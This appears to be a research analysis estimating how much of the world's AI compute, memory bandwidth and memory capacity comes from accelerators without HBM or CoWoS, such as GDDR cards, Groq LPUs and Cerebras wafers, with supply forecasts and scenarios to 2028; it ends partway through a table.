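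Epoch AI makes a similar simplification for Cambricon. It treats the company's cloud sales as consisting entirely of the Siyuan 590, which has 80 GB of HBM, and older products such as the 370 as negligible. The estimate would therefore count any LPDDR cards that Cambricon still sold in 2025 as HBM chips. The effect on the world total is tiny, since all 110,000 or so units would amount to less than 30,000 H100e.

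### Gaming cards are large on paper

Epoch AI excludes gaming, professional and automotive GPUs. It notes that data centres have provided close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years and that the excluded chips are less suitable for major AI work.

Revenue understates how much peak compute gaming cards supply, because the cards are cheap. The RTX 5090 launched at $2,000, which is less than $5,000 per H100e. If Nvidia sells 50 million GeForce GPUs a year and the average one has a quarter of the RTX 5090's speed, together they supply about 5 million H100e a year, up to half of what the tracked AI chips supplied in 2025.

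The case for excluding this compute therefore depends on how people use the cards and how hard it would be to combine them, not on the total being small. The estimates below count GeForce cards only if they are used mainly for AI, and list them separately.

### A world total for 2026

Epoch AI has not yet published a full-year figure for 2026, but its growth rates allow an estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e (20 million minus 16 million). Growth at that rate gives about 5, 6.3, 8 and 10 million for the four quarters of 2026, or 29 million in all.

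Google's chips provide a rough check. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its fiscal third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That would be more than a quarter of world sales at that point, which is consistent with Google owning around a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

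The estimates below assume that 30 million H100e are added in 2026, bringing the stock to about 50 million. That would be 2.5 times the level of a year before, close to the 2.6-fold annual growth in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds faster growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would mean adding 46 million H100e in 2026. But that period includes the surge of 2023, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

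### Converting the counts to H100e

The table gives low, central and high cases in thousands of H100e, calculated by multiplying the last section's unit counts by each product's peak dense 8-bit speed. Where there was only a range, the central case is the geometric mean of its ends (the square root of their product), which suits quantities that are uncertain by a large factor. The figures keep more digits than the evidence supports so that the columns add up.

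| Product | H100e per unit | Stock at end of 2025 | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GDDR data-centre cards | 0.37 to 2025, 0.49 in 2026 | 92 / 248 / 666 | 123 / 328 / 882 |
| Meta MTIA with LPDDR | 0.18 | 27 / 67 / 162 | – |
| First Groq LPU | 0.38 | 21 / 41 / 82 | – |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.61 | – | 61 / 305 / 610 |
| Cerebras wafers | 7.9, or 15.8 for the Turbo | 7 / 9 / 12 | 13 / 20 / 47 |
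| **Total without GeForce** | | **147 / 365 / 922** | **197 / 653 / 1,539** |
| GeForce cards mainly used for AI | 0.33 to 2025, 0.42 in 2026 | 50 / 156 / 495 | 21 / 66 / 210 |
| **Total with GeForce** | | **197 / 521 / 1,417** | **218 / 719 / 1,749** |

The estimate treats GDDR cards sold before 2026 as L40S cards, which overstates the total if many were plain L40s. For 2026, it again assumes that GDDR cards bring in 1% to 5% of Nvidia's computing revenue. That revenue was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, or $148 billion at an annual rate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI sales grow about 70% a year, which would bring computing revenue to roughly $250 billion in 2026. This equals the total for the earlier period, so the estimate uses the same range of 0.25 to 1.8 million cards, but treats them as the faster RTX PRO 6000.

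For Groq's first chip, the central case uses the company's target of 108,000 chips, the low case half that number, and the high case double. The Groq 3 row counts chips in finished racks, with 100,000 LPUs in the low case, 500,000 in the central case and 1 million in the high case. Cerebras had roughly 900 to 1,500 wafers in customers' systems and its own cloud at the end of 2025, and the 2026 column assumes it added 1,700 to 4,000. In the high case, half of the added wafers are Turbos. The estimates include no compute from Meta for 2026 because its new chips use HBM. The GeForce estimates count cards accumulated over three years, mostly RTX 4090s.

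These totals give the outside share:

outside share = HBM-free H100e ÷ (HBM H100e + HBM-free H100e)

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2025 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| The same, with GeForce cards | 1.0% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Output in 2026 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| The same, with GeForce cards | 0.7% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| The same, with GeForce cards | 0.8% | 2.4% | 6.0% |

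An estimate of the world's AI compute based only on HBM and CoWoS would thus be about 2% too low, and probably not more than 5% too low unless gaming cards count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, at 615,000 H100e and Meta Superintelligence Labs at 996,000. The central estimate for HBM-free chips at the end of 2025 is a little over half of SpaceXAI's total, and the high case would be close to Meta's. Unlike those companies' compute, HBM-free chips are spread among many owners.

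These shares are calculated as if Epoch AI's 20 million were all HBM chips. Removing the GDDR revenue that Epoch AI counts as H100s would change the shares by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the missing HBM chips, such as Maia and Gaudi, would lower them slightly. Dividing HBM-free chips sold by HBM chips in operation, at the low figure of 12 million, would cause a larger error, raising the central share from 1.8% to 3%.

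Several products are missing from the estimate because nobody has published a usable count or speed for them. A million Huawei Atlas 300I Duo cards would equal 0.14 million H100e and add about 0.7 percentage points to the share at the end of 2025. A million of Nvidia's small L4 cards would add slightly less. Even if each of Qualcomm's AI200 cards equalled an H100 and Humain received its entire order in 2026, the share of that year's output would rise by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Omissions of this size could raise the central estimate towards 3%, but not to 10%.

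### The same sum by memory bandwidth

Epoch AI has also estimated the total memory bandwidth of AI chips by multiplying shipments by each chip's specification. The hardest part was deciding how many of Nvidia's Hopper chips were H200s, which have faster memory than H100s but are grouped with them in Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI assumed an S-shaped transition from H100s to H200s and fitted it to six pieces of public evidence, such as reports of H200 stocks. The total, which excludes Groq and Cerebras, is about 70 million TB/s, and ranges from 68 to 75 million depending on which versions of the less certain chips are assumed.

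Including Cerebras and Groq raises the HBM-free share of the world's AI memory bandwidth to a third. At the end of 2025, Cerebras's roughly 1,200 wafers had about 25 million TB/s in total, and 108,000 of Groq's first chips would have had another 8.6 million. The GDDR and LPDDR products together had less than 0.7 million, bringing the total for all HBM-free chips to 34.5 million TB/s.

For 2026, HBM-free chips would supply a higher share of new memory bandwidth, 55%, if HBM chips kept the same ratio of bandwidth to compute. At that ratio, 30 million H100e would add about 105 million TB/s, while half a million Groq 3 LPUs would add 75 million TB/s and 2,500 wafers at least 52 million. In Epoch AI's longer trend, HBM bandwidth grows faster than compute, by a factor of about 4.1 a year. On that trend the HBM-free share would be 37%, still far above the 2% of arithmetic these chips supply.

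These percentages are a very poor guide to how much AI the world can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 48,000 racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025, with a combined memory bandwidth of 27.6 million TB/s. Cerebras's 1,200 wafers had nearly as much bandwidth as all of those racks. But the wafers have only about 53 TB of SRAM in total, which is enough for about 50 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Three of the racks could hold as much.

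In practice, SRAM chips also use very little of their bandwidth. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware and found that the GPUs achieved about 30% of their bandwidth and 65% of their peak arithmetic speed. The third-party test of the Groq 3 LPX rack reached about 0.3% of the rack's bandwidth limit. Applying 30% to off-chip memory and 0.3% to SRAM would cut the outside share at the end of 2025 from 33% to 1.4%. This adjustment is too large, because the LPX test had only one user at a time, but it shows that the 33% figure is a poor guide to the bandwidth used in practice.

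The comparison is also inconsistent, because the 70 million TB/s figure leaves out the SRAM in GPUs. An H100's cores can read about 30 TB/s from its SRAM, nine times the speed of its HBM. This SRAM is left out because it is too small to hold a model's weights, but counting all on-chip bandwidth would make the HBM-free share look small again. Leaving out SRAM on every chip puts the share of bandwidth outside the memory and packaging limits at about 1%.

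### The same sum by memory capacity

Nobody seems to have published the total memory of the world's AI chips, but the rack figures in the same Epoch AI article allow an estimate. The article gives 27,000 GB200 racks with 13.4 TB of HBM each and 21,000 GB300 racks with 20.7 TB each, or about 800,000 TB in total. These racks provide roughly 40% of the world's peak arithmetic. If the other chips have similar memory per unit of compute, the world total is about 2 million TB.

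This estimate is roughly consistent with HBM sales. At $15 per gigabyte, the $35 billion spent on HBM in 2025 would have bought 2.3 million TB. After packaging losses and sales to other buyers, about 1.7 million TB would have gone into the four largest designers' chips, some of which were still in stock at the end of the year.

Among accelerators without HBM, 670,000 L40S cards have 32,000 TB of memory and 370,000 second-generation MTIA chips have 47,000 TB. All the SRAM at Groq and Cerebras adds less than 100 TB. Accelerators outside the limits therefore hold 3.8% of total memory capacity, about twice their share of compute, because cheap memory is the main attraction of these designs. The MTIA figure is probably too high, since Meta's first version had only half as much memory.

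The AI200 barely affects the compute estimate, but it could matter for the memory estimate. Each card has 768 GB, so Humain's planned 48,000 to 125,000 cards would have 37,000 to 96,000 TB. The central estimate for the other accelerators in this category is about 65,000 TB in 2026. If Qualcomm delivered 125,000 cards that year, the total could more than double, raising the category's share of 2026 memory from 2% to about 5%.

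| Measure | Stock at end of 2025, central (range) | Output in 2026, central (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.4% (2.2–12.7%) | – |
| Peak dense 8-bit speed | 1.8% (0.7–4.4%) | 2.1% (0.7–4.9%) |
| Memory bandwidth, including Groq's and Cerebras's SRAM | 33% (25–42%) | 55% (33–73%) |
| Memory bandwidth, off-chip memory only | 0.9% (0.4–2.4%) | 1.0% (0.4–2.7%) |
| Memory capacity | 3.8% (1.5–9.2%) | 2.1% (0.8–5.5%) |

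All rows exclude GeForce cards. The share by number of chips uses Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million chips, which happens to match the total in H100e. The share of HBM-free chips is three times as large by number as by speed because most of them are small.

### Choosing a measure for each question

Peak arithmetic speed is the best measure of how much compute an estimate based on HBM and CoWoS leaves out. It is also a fair guide to prefill capacity, because arithmetic speed limits prefill at every batch size in the example from Epoch AI's inference model. It is an upper limit for training, because slow links keep most HBM-free chips out of large clusters.

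H100e counts need adjusting for decode. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each H100e of GDDR compute was about a third as useful as an H100e of B300 compute. A wafer or an LPU could at most use all of its peak speed, which is about six times the fraction that the B300 used. If GDDR and LPDDR compute is counted at one-third of its H100e and SRAM compute at six times, accelerators outside the memory and packaging limits make up 2% of the stock at the end of 2025 and about 6% of the output in 2026. The 6% figure is closer to a ceiling than an estimate, because no SRAM system has come near full use of its arithmetic in public tests.

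Newer HBM chips also produce more tokens than their H100e suggests. Li finds that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. GDDR cards therefore matter less for such work than their share of peak speed implies. Memory capacity matters most for how many large models operators can keep loaded, or how many long contexts they can serve at once.

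Bandwidth figures that include SRAM are useful only for identifying which companies can offer very fast output to individual users. They overstate that capability but do identify the right companies. A buyer who wants thousands of tokens per second has few choices outside Groq and Cerebras, even though they have little compute.

Another approach defines AI compute by performance alone, regardless of memory and packaging. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of AI development, counts a chip if its total processing performance (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits) is at least 4,000 and its performance density (that figure divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 4. The L40S qualifies, with 5,864 and 9.6, as do the RTX PRO 6000 and both of Groq's chips. The WSE-3 meets the density threshold at 16 bits, with 5.4, but its density at 8 bits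 is only 2.7. Meta's second MTIA chip does not qualify because its total processing performance is 2,832. Excluding MTIA lowers the central estimate of the share at the end of 2025 to 1.5%.

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 also pass both tests, so this definition, taken literally, would include every one that Nvidia has sold to gamers. A performance threshold therefore still needs a rule about use or product type.

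### What drives the range

Uncertainty about Nvidia's GDDR revenue, assumed to be 1% to 5% of its data-centre computing revenue, accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the low and high cases at the end of 2025. Even a single yearly sales figure from Nvidia for its PCIe cards without HBM would remove most of the uncertainty about the older stock.

Groq 3 affects the 2026 estimate almost as much, and its effect depends on the stage of production at which chips are counted. The central estimate counts half a million LPUs in finished racks. If Samsung increased production steadily from March to August and then held it at 10,000 wafers a month, it would start about 70,000 wafers during the year. At a 60% yield, those wafers would produce 2.5 million LPUs, or 1.5 million H100e, and counting them would raise the outside share from 2% to 6%. A fair comparison would count HBM chips at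 the same stage, which would increase the world total by roughly 40% and lower the share to about 4%. Wang's wafer figure is a single press estimate, so either result could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The estimate depends on which GeForce cards are counted, and the number used mainly for AI is unknown. Counting only those cards adds less than one percentage point to the share at the end of 2025 in the central case and about two in the high case. Counting every GeForce card would add far more than all the other HBM-free chips together.

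Cerebras has the best records, but doubling its wafer count would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the central estimate of the outside share by compute for either date. It accounts for so much of the total bandwidth that the same change would raise the outside share by bandwidth at the end of 2025 from 33% to 46%.

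## Supply evidence and forecasts: how far the share could grow

HBM-free chips supply only about 2% of AI compute, so doubling or tripling their output would take a small part of the world's logic wafers and ordinary DRAM. But both are also scarce in late 2026, and companies making HBM-free chips still have to compete for them.

### Logic wafers at TSMC

AI designers used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic in 2025, which seems to leave plenty of room for growth. Epoch AI estimates from revenue that TSMC shipped about 1.28 million 3 nm wafers and 2.17 million 5 nm wafers that year. SemiAnalysis's quarterly counts for 3 nm are a little lower. One percent of Epoch's combined total is about 34,500 wafers. With 62 large dies per wafer and a 60% yield, as in the earlier B200 calculation, that makes 1.28 million working dies.

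The compute in those dies depends on the design:

- As RTX PRO 6000 cards, they would supply 0.63 million H100e, about as much as the central estimate for all HBM-free chips in 2026.
- As uncut Cerebras wafers, the same silicon would supply 0.27 million H100e, or twice that at the Turbo's clock speed.
- As the withdrawn GDDR7 version of Rubin CPX, it would supply 3.8 to 6.4 million H100e.

A newer design would thus be worth far more than a few extra wafers.

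Getting that one percent is harder than it was in 2025. TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). That is 20% to 31% more than Epoch AI's estimate of shipments at the end of 2025, but it still did not meet demand. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity all remained short in September and that Nvidia and Apple took most of the supply. In October TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* ["TSMC's quarterly profit hits a record as AI demand speeds up its global expansion"], 2026).

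New factories won't add much supply before 2028. TSMC will start production at an extra 3 nm plant in Tainan in the first half of that year (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). It has brought its second Arizona plant forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, *台积电法说会* ("TSMC's earnings call"). Wafers spend about three months in a factory, so chips from Arizona would also mostly reach customers in 2028.

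The 5 nm family matters more for existing HBM-free chips, because both the RTX PRO cards and Cerebras's wafers use it. The evidence about its supply is indirect. 郑 reports that 3 nm made up 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and 5 nm made up 28%. If wafers still bring in about 88% of the company's total revenue, 3 nm sales roughly doubled in a year to $13.6 billion, while 5 nm sales rose only 6% to $11.5 billion. Chen does not list 5 nm among the shortages. Nvidia is also moving from Blackwell, which uses the 5 nm family, to Rubin, which uses 3 nm. Nvidia's AI chips took 7.4% of advanced logic in 2025, or about 255,000 wafers. If Nvidia used a tenth of those wafers for GDDR cards, it could make nearly a million more cards.

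Phones, which bring in 21% of TSMC's revenue, could also free some wafers, because expensive memory is reducing the number of phones that manufacturers build. The supply of 5 nm wafers probably doesn't limit HBM-free chips yet, but a new 3 nm design like Rubin CPX would have to take wafers from lucrative products sold by TSMC's largest customers, including Nvidia's own HBM chips.

### Samsung's 4 nm line

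Samsung makes Groq's LPUs, so they avoid TSMC's shortage. But Shaik (2026), in *Samsung Foundry's 4nm production fully booked through next year*, reports that Samsung has sold its 4 nm capacity through 2027 and is offering customers 5 nm instead. Samsung's factories as a whole were running at 70% to 80% of capacity shortly before, so the shortage is specific to the 4 nm process. Moving the LPU to 5 nm would require a redesign and make the chip slower or larger.

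Tom's Hardware's *Samsung raises advanced foundry prices by up to 15%* cites a Reuters report that American and Chinese customers now pay Samsung 10% to 15% more for 4 nm wafers, and that its Pyeongtaek line has been full since late 2025. Samsung serves American customers first and turns away some Chinese orders, which helps Nvidia. It also reserves some capacity for its own products.

One of those products is the base die of Samsung's HBM stacks, so LPUs and HBM partly compete for the same logic wafers. Samsung earns money from both and has to choose between them if demand for both keeps rising.

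Wang's projection of more than 15,000 wafers a month for Groq 3 in 2027 presumably falls within the capacity that Samsung has already promised. Making many more would mean displacing another customer. *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Samsung's contract-manufacturing business as running out of capacity just as OpenAI announced that it was producing and researching chips with Samsung. At a 60% yield, each extra 1,000 wafers a month would add about 430,000 LPUs a year, or 260,000 H100e.

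Samsung may also make the next-generation chip, the LP40. It was negotiating for the work in June, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). Patel and colleagues had expected TSMC to make the LP40 and package it with CoWoS-R. If Samsung wins the order and uses its own packaging, a limit based on TSMC's CoWoS capacity would not apply to the chip.

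### Why GDDR, LPDDR and HBM compete for wafers

GDDR7, LPDDR and HBM use the same kind of DRAM cell but differ in the circuits around the cells, how they connect to a processor, and packaging. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's supply in factories that can switch between the three types, so each company decides every quarter how to divide its wafers. Making more of one type leaves fewer wafers for the others until somebody builds a new factory.

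HBM uses the most wafer area per gigabyte. At the densities given earlier for SK Hynix's HBM3 and DDR4, it takes 1.85 times as much as ordinary DRAM (0.296 ÷ 0.16), largely because its vertical connections take up space. Some stacks also fail. Patel and colleagues illustrate this with a 99% success rate for each added layer, which leaves about 92% of 8-layer stacks and 87% of 12-layer stacks working. For 12-layer stacks, this raises the ratio to about 2.1 (1.85 ÷ 0.87), before counting the lower yield of the individual dies. Micron has put the overall ratio for HBM3E at about three to one.

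The table uses these ratios to compare how much DRAM wafer area each accelerator needs for its compute. The last column converts each gigabyte of HBM into the 2.1 to 3 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM that would use the same area. It assumes GDDR, LPDDR and DDR5 are equally dense, which somewhat understates the area GDDR needs. The table excludes memory attached to each server's central processor.

| Accelerator | DRAM per H100e | Ordinary DRAM using the same wafer area |
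|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 (HBM) | 120 GB | 250–360 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin (HBM) | 32 GB | 70–100 GB |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 196 GB | 196 GB |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 291 GB | 291 GB |
| Groq 3 LPU, with a full tray of DDR5 | 52 GB | 52 GB |
| Cerebras CS-3, with its memory server | 760 GB | 760 GB |

The RTX PRO 6000 needs less DRAM area per H100e than a B300 but two to three times as much as a Rubin GPU. Qualcomm's LPDDR card has no clear advantage over the B300. Cerebras needs the most if a customer buys the full 6 TB of server memory for KV caches. Only the LPU uses clearly less than current HBM chips. Avoiding HBM therefore gives much less protection from a general DRAM shortage than from a shortage of HBM alone.

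Qualcomm's customers pay for memory capacity as well as peak compute, so a large amount of DRAM per H100e is part of what they are buying.

### GDDR and LPDDR in the 2026 shortage

The general shortage arrived in 2026. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) ("Third-quarter memory prices still supported by AI server demand, but rises narrow") reports that TrendForce described DRAM as extremely short in the third quarter and expected contract prices to rise 13% to 18%. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected another 10% to 15% rise for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter. Together, the two rises would increase prices by 24% to 36% in half a year, on top of earlier increases.

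GDDR is in particularly short supply. According to TrendForce's fourth-quarter analysis, reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* ("Memory prices climb again, with DRAM and NAND both up in the fourth quarter") (蘇, 2026), AI chips are the main source of growing demand for GDDR7, but output stays limited because memory makers give their most advanced capacity to server DRAM. They are also ending GDDR6 production, which affects the L40S and Tenstorrent's cards, although some PC brands have started to consider GDDR6 again as a cheaper option.

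The 3 GB GDDR7 memory chips used in AI cards cost two to three times as much as 2 GB chips, or 1.3 to 2 times as much per gigabyte, according to *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026). Nvidia reportedly held back a line of gaming cards because of this cost. Each RTX PRO 6000 needs 32 of the 3 GB chips, but it sells for much more than a gaming card, so the cost is easier to absorb. In September, Micron reportedly stopped making its 2 GB chips, only months after increasing production (Murtaza, 2026, *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7*).

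Gamers are losing this competition. TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026) reports that PC Partner, which makes graphics cards, blamed AI demand for shortages of both GDDR6 and GDDR7. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) found prices still soaring in November. The easiest way for GDDR accelerators to grow during the shortage is probably for Nvidia to move GDDR7 from gaming cards to RTX PRO cards, which earn far more per gigabyte. The memory for a million RTX 5090s, at 32 GB each, would be enough for about 330,000 RTX PRO 6000s, although board makers would need it in 3 GB chips.

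LPDDR buyers face a similar shortage. 蘇 reports that allocations for phones remain tight because memory makers keep moving capacity to servers, and that phone production is shrinking. A data-centre customer such as Qualcomm can outbid a maker of cheap phones, but it also has to compete with buyers of the LPDDR modules now used alongside HBM-based GPUs in AI servers.

The DRAM shortage looks unlikely to ease soon. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects it to worsen in 2027 as large customers lock up output in long-term agreements. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts for 2027 that add up to a further price rise of 8% to 31%, mostly in the first half. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects smaller increases and stable prices from the middle of 2027.

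### The cost advantage over HBM

The same TrendForce forecast puts HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, the 288 GB in a Rubin GPU would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. A B300 has the same amount of HBM3E, which costs $4,300 at $15 per gigabyte.

However, Rubin is so much faster that its memory still costs less per H100e than the B300's, at $780 to $1,420 compared with about $1,800. Before the shortage, GDDR cost about $5 per gigabyte, or $980 per H100e for an RTX PRO 6000, and its price has since risen. GDDR is still cheaper per gigabyte than HBM, but GDDR cards no longer have an obvious advantage in memory cost per unit of peak compute.

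### Substrates, buildings and power

Every large chip, with or without CoWoS, also needs a package substrate, the small circuit board that connects the silicon to the main board. An LPU package supplies 0.61 H100e and a Rubin package about 8.9, so matching one Rubin takes about 15 LPUs. Rubin's substrate is larger and more complex, but probably not 15 times as large, so LPUs probably need more substrate for the same compute. A substrate shortage could therefore limit the supply of LPUs more than that of HBM chips. It would affect Cerebras less, because Cerebras mounts whole wafers in its own assembly.

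Shortages of power and buildings already limit Cerebras and are likely to limit others. A WSE-3 provides about 0.32 H100e per kilowatt, an RTX PRO 6000 about 0.8 and a B300 about 1.7, not counting the rest of each server. An operator maximizing peak compute from a fixed power supply would therefore choose HBM chips over GDDR cards or wafers. Some LPDDR designs are more efficient. Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra provides 2.9 H100e per kilowatt despite its old manufacturing process, which makes LPDDR the most promising HBM-free memory where electricity is the main constraint.

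### Demand for inference and fast output

Most HBM-free chips are for inference, so forecasts for them usually start from the growth of inference. Deloitte, a consulting firm, predicted in late 2025 that inference would take about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. It also expected sales of chips optimised for inference to exceed $50 billion in 2026, but thought most of the work would still run on more expensive general-purpose AI chips.

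Estimates for individual developers can look very different. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to running models for users. The rest paid for research and training, some of which also consists of generating text. The share of spending attributed to inference depends heavily on whether that generation is counted.

The exact fraction of compute used for inference makes little difference here. If two-thirds of the compute added in 2026 is for inference, that is about 20 million H100e, and HBM-free chips supply roughly 3% of it. Their supply could grow many times over before inference demand limited it, so their growth depends on how much of that demand they can win from HBM chips.

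Some customers pay a lot for fast output, as the sixfold price of Anthropic's fast Claude service suggests. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is stronger evidence because it is so large. OpenAI will pay $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year, or about $18,000 to $37,000 a year per H100e across the range of systems and power allowances considered earlier. An H100 costs about $10,000 a year at the $1.17 an hour that SemiAnalysis lists. OpenAI is therefore willing to pay roughly two to three and a half times as much per unit of peak compute, though a rental company would add a profit margin to the H100's cost, and OpenAI's warrants for Cerebras shares reduce the price it effectively pays.

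Long contexts count against SRAM designs because their KV caches take up more memory. Patel and colleagues point out that contexts regularly exceed hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that operators have had to serve reasoning models in smaller batches to make room for the caches. They also argue that developers enlarge their models and contexts to fill whatever HBM becomes available. If so, the amount of memory SRAM designs need will keep growing. Nvidia planned in 2025 to give each Rubin Ultra GPU 1 TB of HBM, as much as the SRAM in eight LPX racks. Models with smaller KV caches, such as DeepSeek V4, weaken this argument but don't remove it, because the weights still need memory.

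### Forecasts for each kind of chip

No public forecast covers all HBM-free accelerators, and forecasts for individual products mostly come from the companies that make them. Peddie also quotes Rambus, which says cheaper memory such as GDDR and DDR is often enough for inference. Rambus sells controllers and interface chips for such memory.

| Memory | Forecast or target | Source and its interest | What it implies |
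|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | More than 15,000 Groq 3 wafers a month in 2027 | Wang, a trade journalist with no apparent stake, using unattributed estimates | About 4 million H100e a year at 60% yield |
| SRAM | 750 MW for OpenAI by 2028 | Cerebras, which sells shares, but the contract is binding | 0.2–0.3 million H100e in total |
| GDDR | AI chips keep raising GDDR7 demand, with limited output | TrendForce, which sells market research, reported by 蘇 | No volume given |
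| LPDDR | 200 MW of AI200 and AI250 racks for Humain | Qualcomm and Humain, the seller and its customer | 48,000–125,000 cards, speed unpublished |
| Stacked LPDDR | AI300 with 54 times the AI200's bandwidth, in fiscal 2027 | Qualcomm, reported by Peddie | No volume given |

The first row is by far the largest but has the weakest evidence. Cerebras's contract is the best-documented forecast in the table, yet it would add compute equal to less than 1% of what HBM chips supply in 2026 alone. There is no volume forecast for GDDR cards, which probably make up about half of today's HBM-free compute.

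### Reasons to expect a larger share

A buyer who wants more AI compute in 2027 may be unable to get enough HBM, whose supply Peddie describes as fully committed. CoWoS is also in short supply, and both depend on a few companies. An HBM-free chip can therefore find buyers without being better than a Rubin GPU, as long as it is worth buying in addition to one.

Nvidia is in a good position to sell such chips. Groq and Cerebras spent years trying to win customers one at a time, whereas Nvidia can offer LPX to every company already buying its GPU racks. It can also make LPUs without giving up its TSMC or CoWoS allocation, so each one it sells is extra revenue. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) calls the Groq deal a sign of a fundamental shift in how inference will use memory, but also describes it as an opportunity for the DRAM industry.

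The cost of memory gives customers another reason to try chips that deliver more output from less DRAM. Of the products on sale, that mainly means the LPU. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but spending on everything except memory would fall from 105 to 95 between 2026 and 2027.

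### Reasons to expect a small share

Compute from HBM-based chips can grow quickly even if the supply of HBM doesn't. A Rubin GPU has the same 288 GB of HBM as a B300 but about 3.7 times the peak 8-bit speed, so replacing every B300 with a Rubin would raise peak compute by that factor without using more HBM. CoWoS capacity and HBM supply are also rising. Estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from about 70,000 a year earlier. Average capacity over 2026 would be about 60% higher than in 2025.

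HBM-free products improve less often, and the LPU's planned revision and Cerebras's Turbo both use the existing manufacturing process. To maintain their share of compute, the makers of HBM-free products would have to increase production almost as fast as total AI compute grows.

Cost per token is a harder problem, because SRAM capacity is expensive and GDDR cards at best roughly match an H100's cost per token. As newer HBM chips lower the cost of ordinary output, HBM-free chips have to rely on customers who want extreme speed, run small models or can't get anything else. The last group will disappear if the shortage ends.

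Successful product lines may also leave the category as their designs change. Meta's newer MTIA chips use HBM, Rubin CPX has reportedly changed to HBM4, and the LP40 may use CoWoS. Qualcomm, Cerebras and d-Matrix plan to stack DRAM on or under their processors. Designers who start without HBM tend to want more capacity or bandwidth later, and stacked memory is the usual way to get both. An estimate based on HBM and CoWoS would include some of these successors, so the share outside it would shrink even if chip production didn't fall.

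On balance, the second set of reasons is stronger in the long run. The first could still matter a lot in 2027, when supplies will be tight and Nvidia will have its first full year of LPX sales.

### Three scenarios to 2028

The scenarios start from the central estimates for 2026, which are 0.65 million H100e of HBM-free output and 30 million from HBM chips. For later years,

HBM-free ÷ HBM output in 2028 = (0.65 ÷ 30) × (HBM-free growth ÷ HBM growth)

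where growth means the increase over the two years together.

In the low scenario, HBM output grows 3.3-fold each year, the rate Epoch AI found for the period since 2022. HBM-free output grows 1.7-fold, in line with Nvidia's AI revenue. This could happen if few customers buy LPX and high GDDR7 prices limit output of the cards.

The middle scenario uses the more recent growth rate of 2.5 for HBM chips. HBM-free output quadruples in 2027, mainly because LPX is on sale all year, and doubles in 2028. Nvidia would finish about 3 million LPUs in 2027, well below the roughly 5 million that Wang's wafer figures would allow, because it takes months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a rack. In 2028, Nvidia would use the full 15,000 wafers a month.

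In the high scenario, shortages reduce HBM growth to 1.8-fold a year, slightly more than CoWoS expansion alone would give in 2026. HBM-free output grows sixfold in 2027, which requires Wang's figures to be right and Nvidia to sell everything. It then triples in 2028. That would require Samsung to put about 44,000 wafers a month into LPUs, or Nvidia to sell nearly 2 million GDDR7 prefill chips like the first version of Rubin CPX.

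| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM growth per year | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
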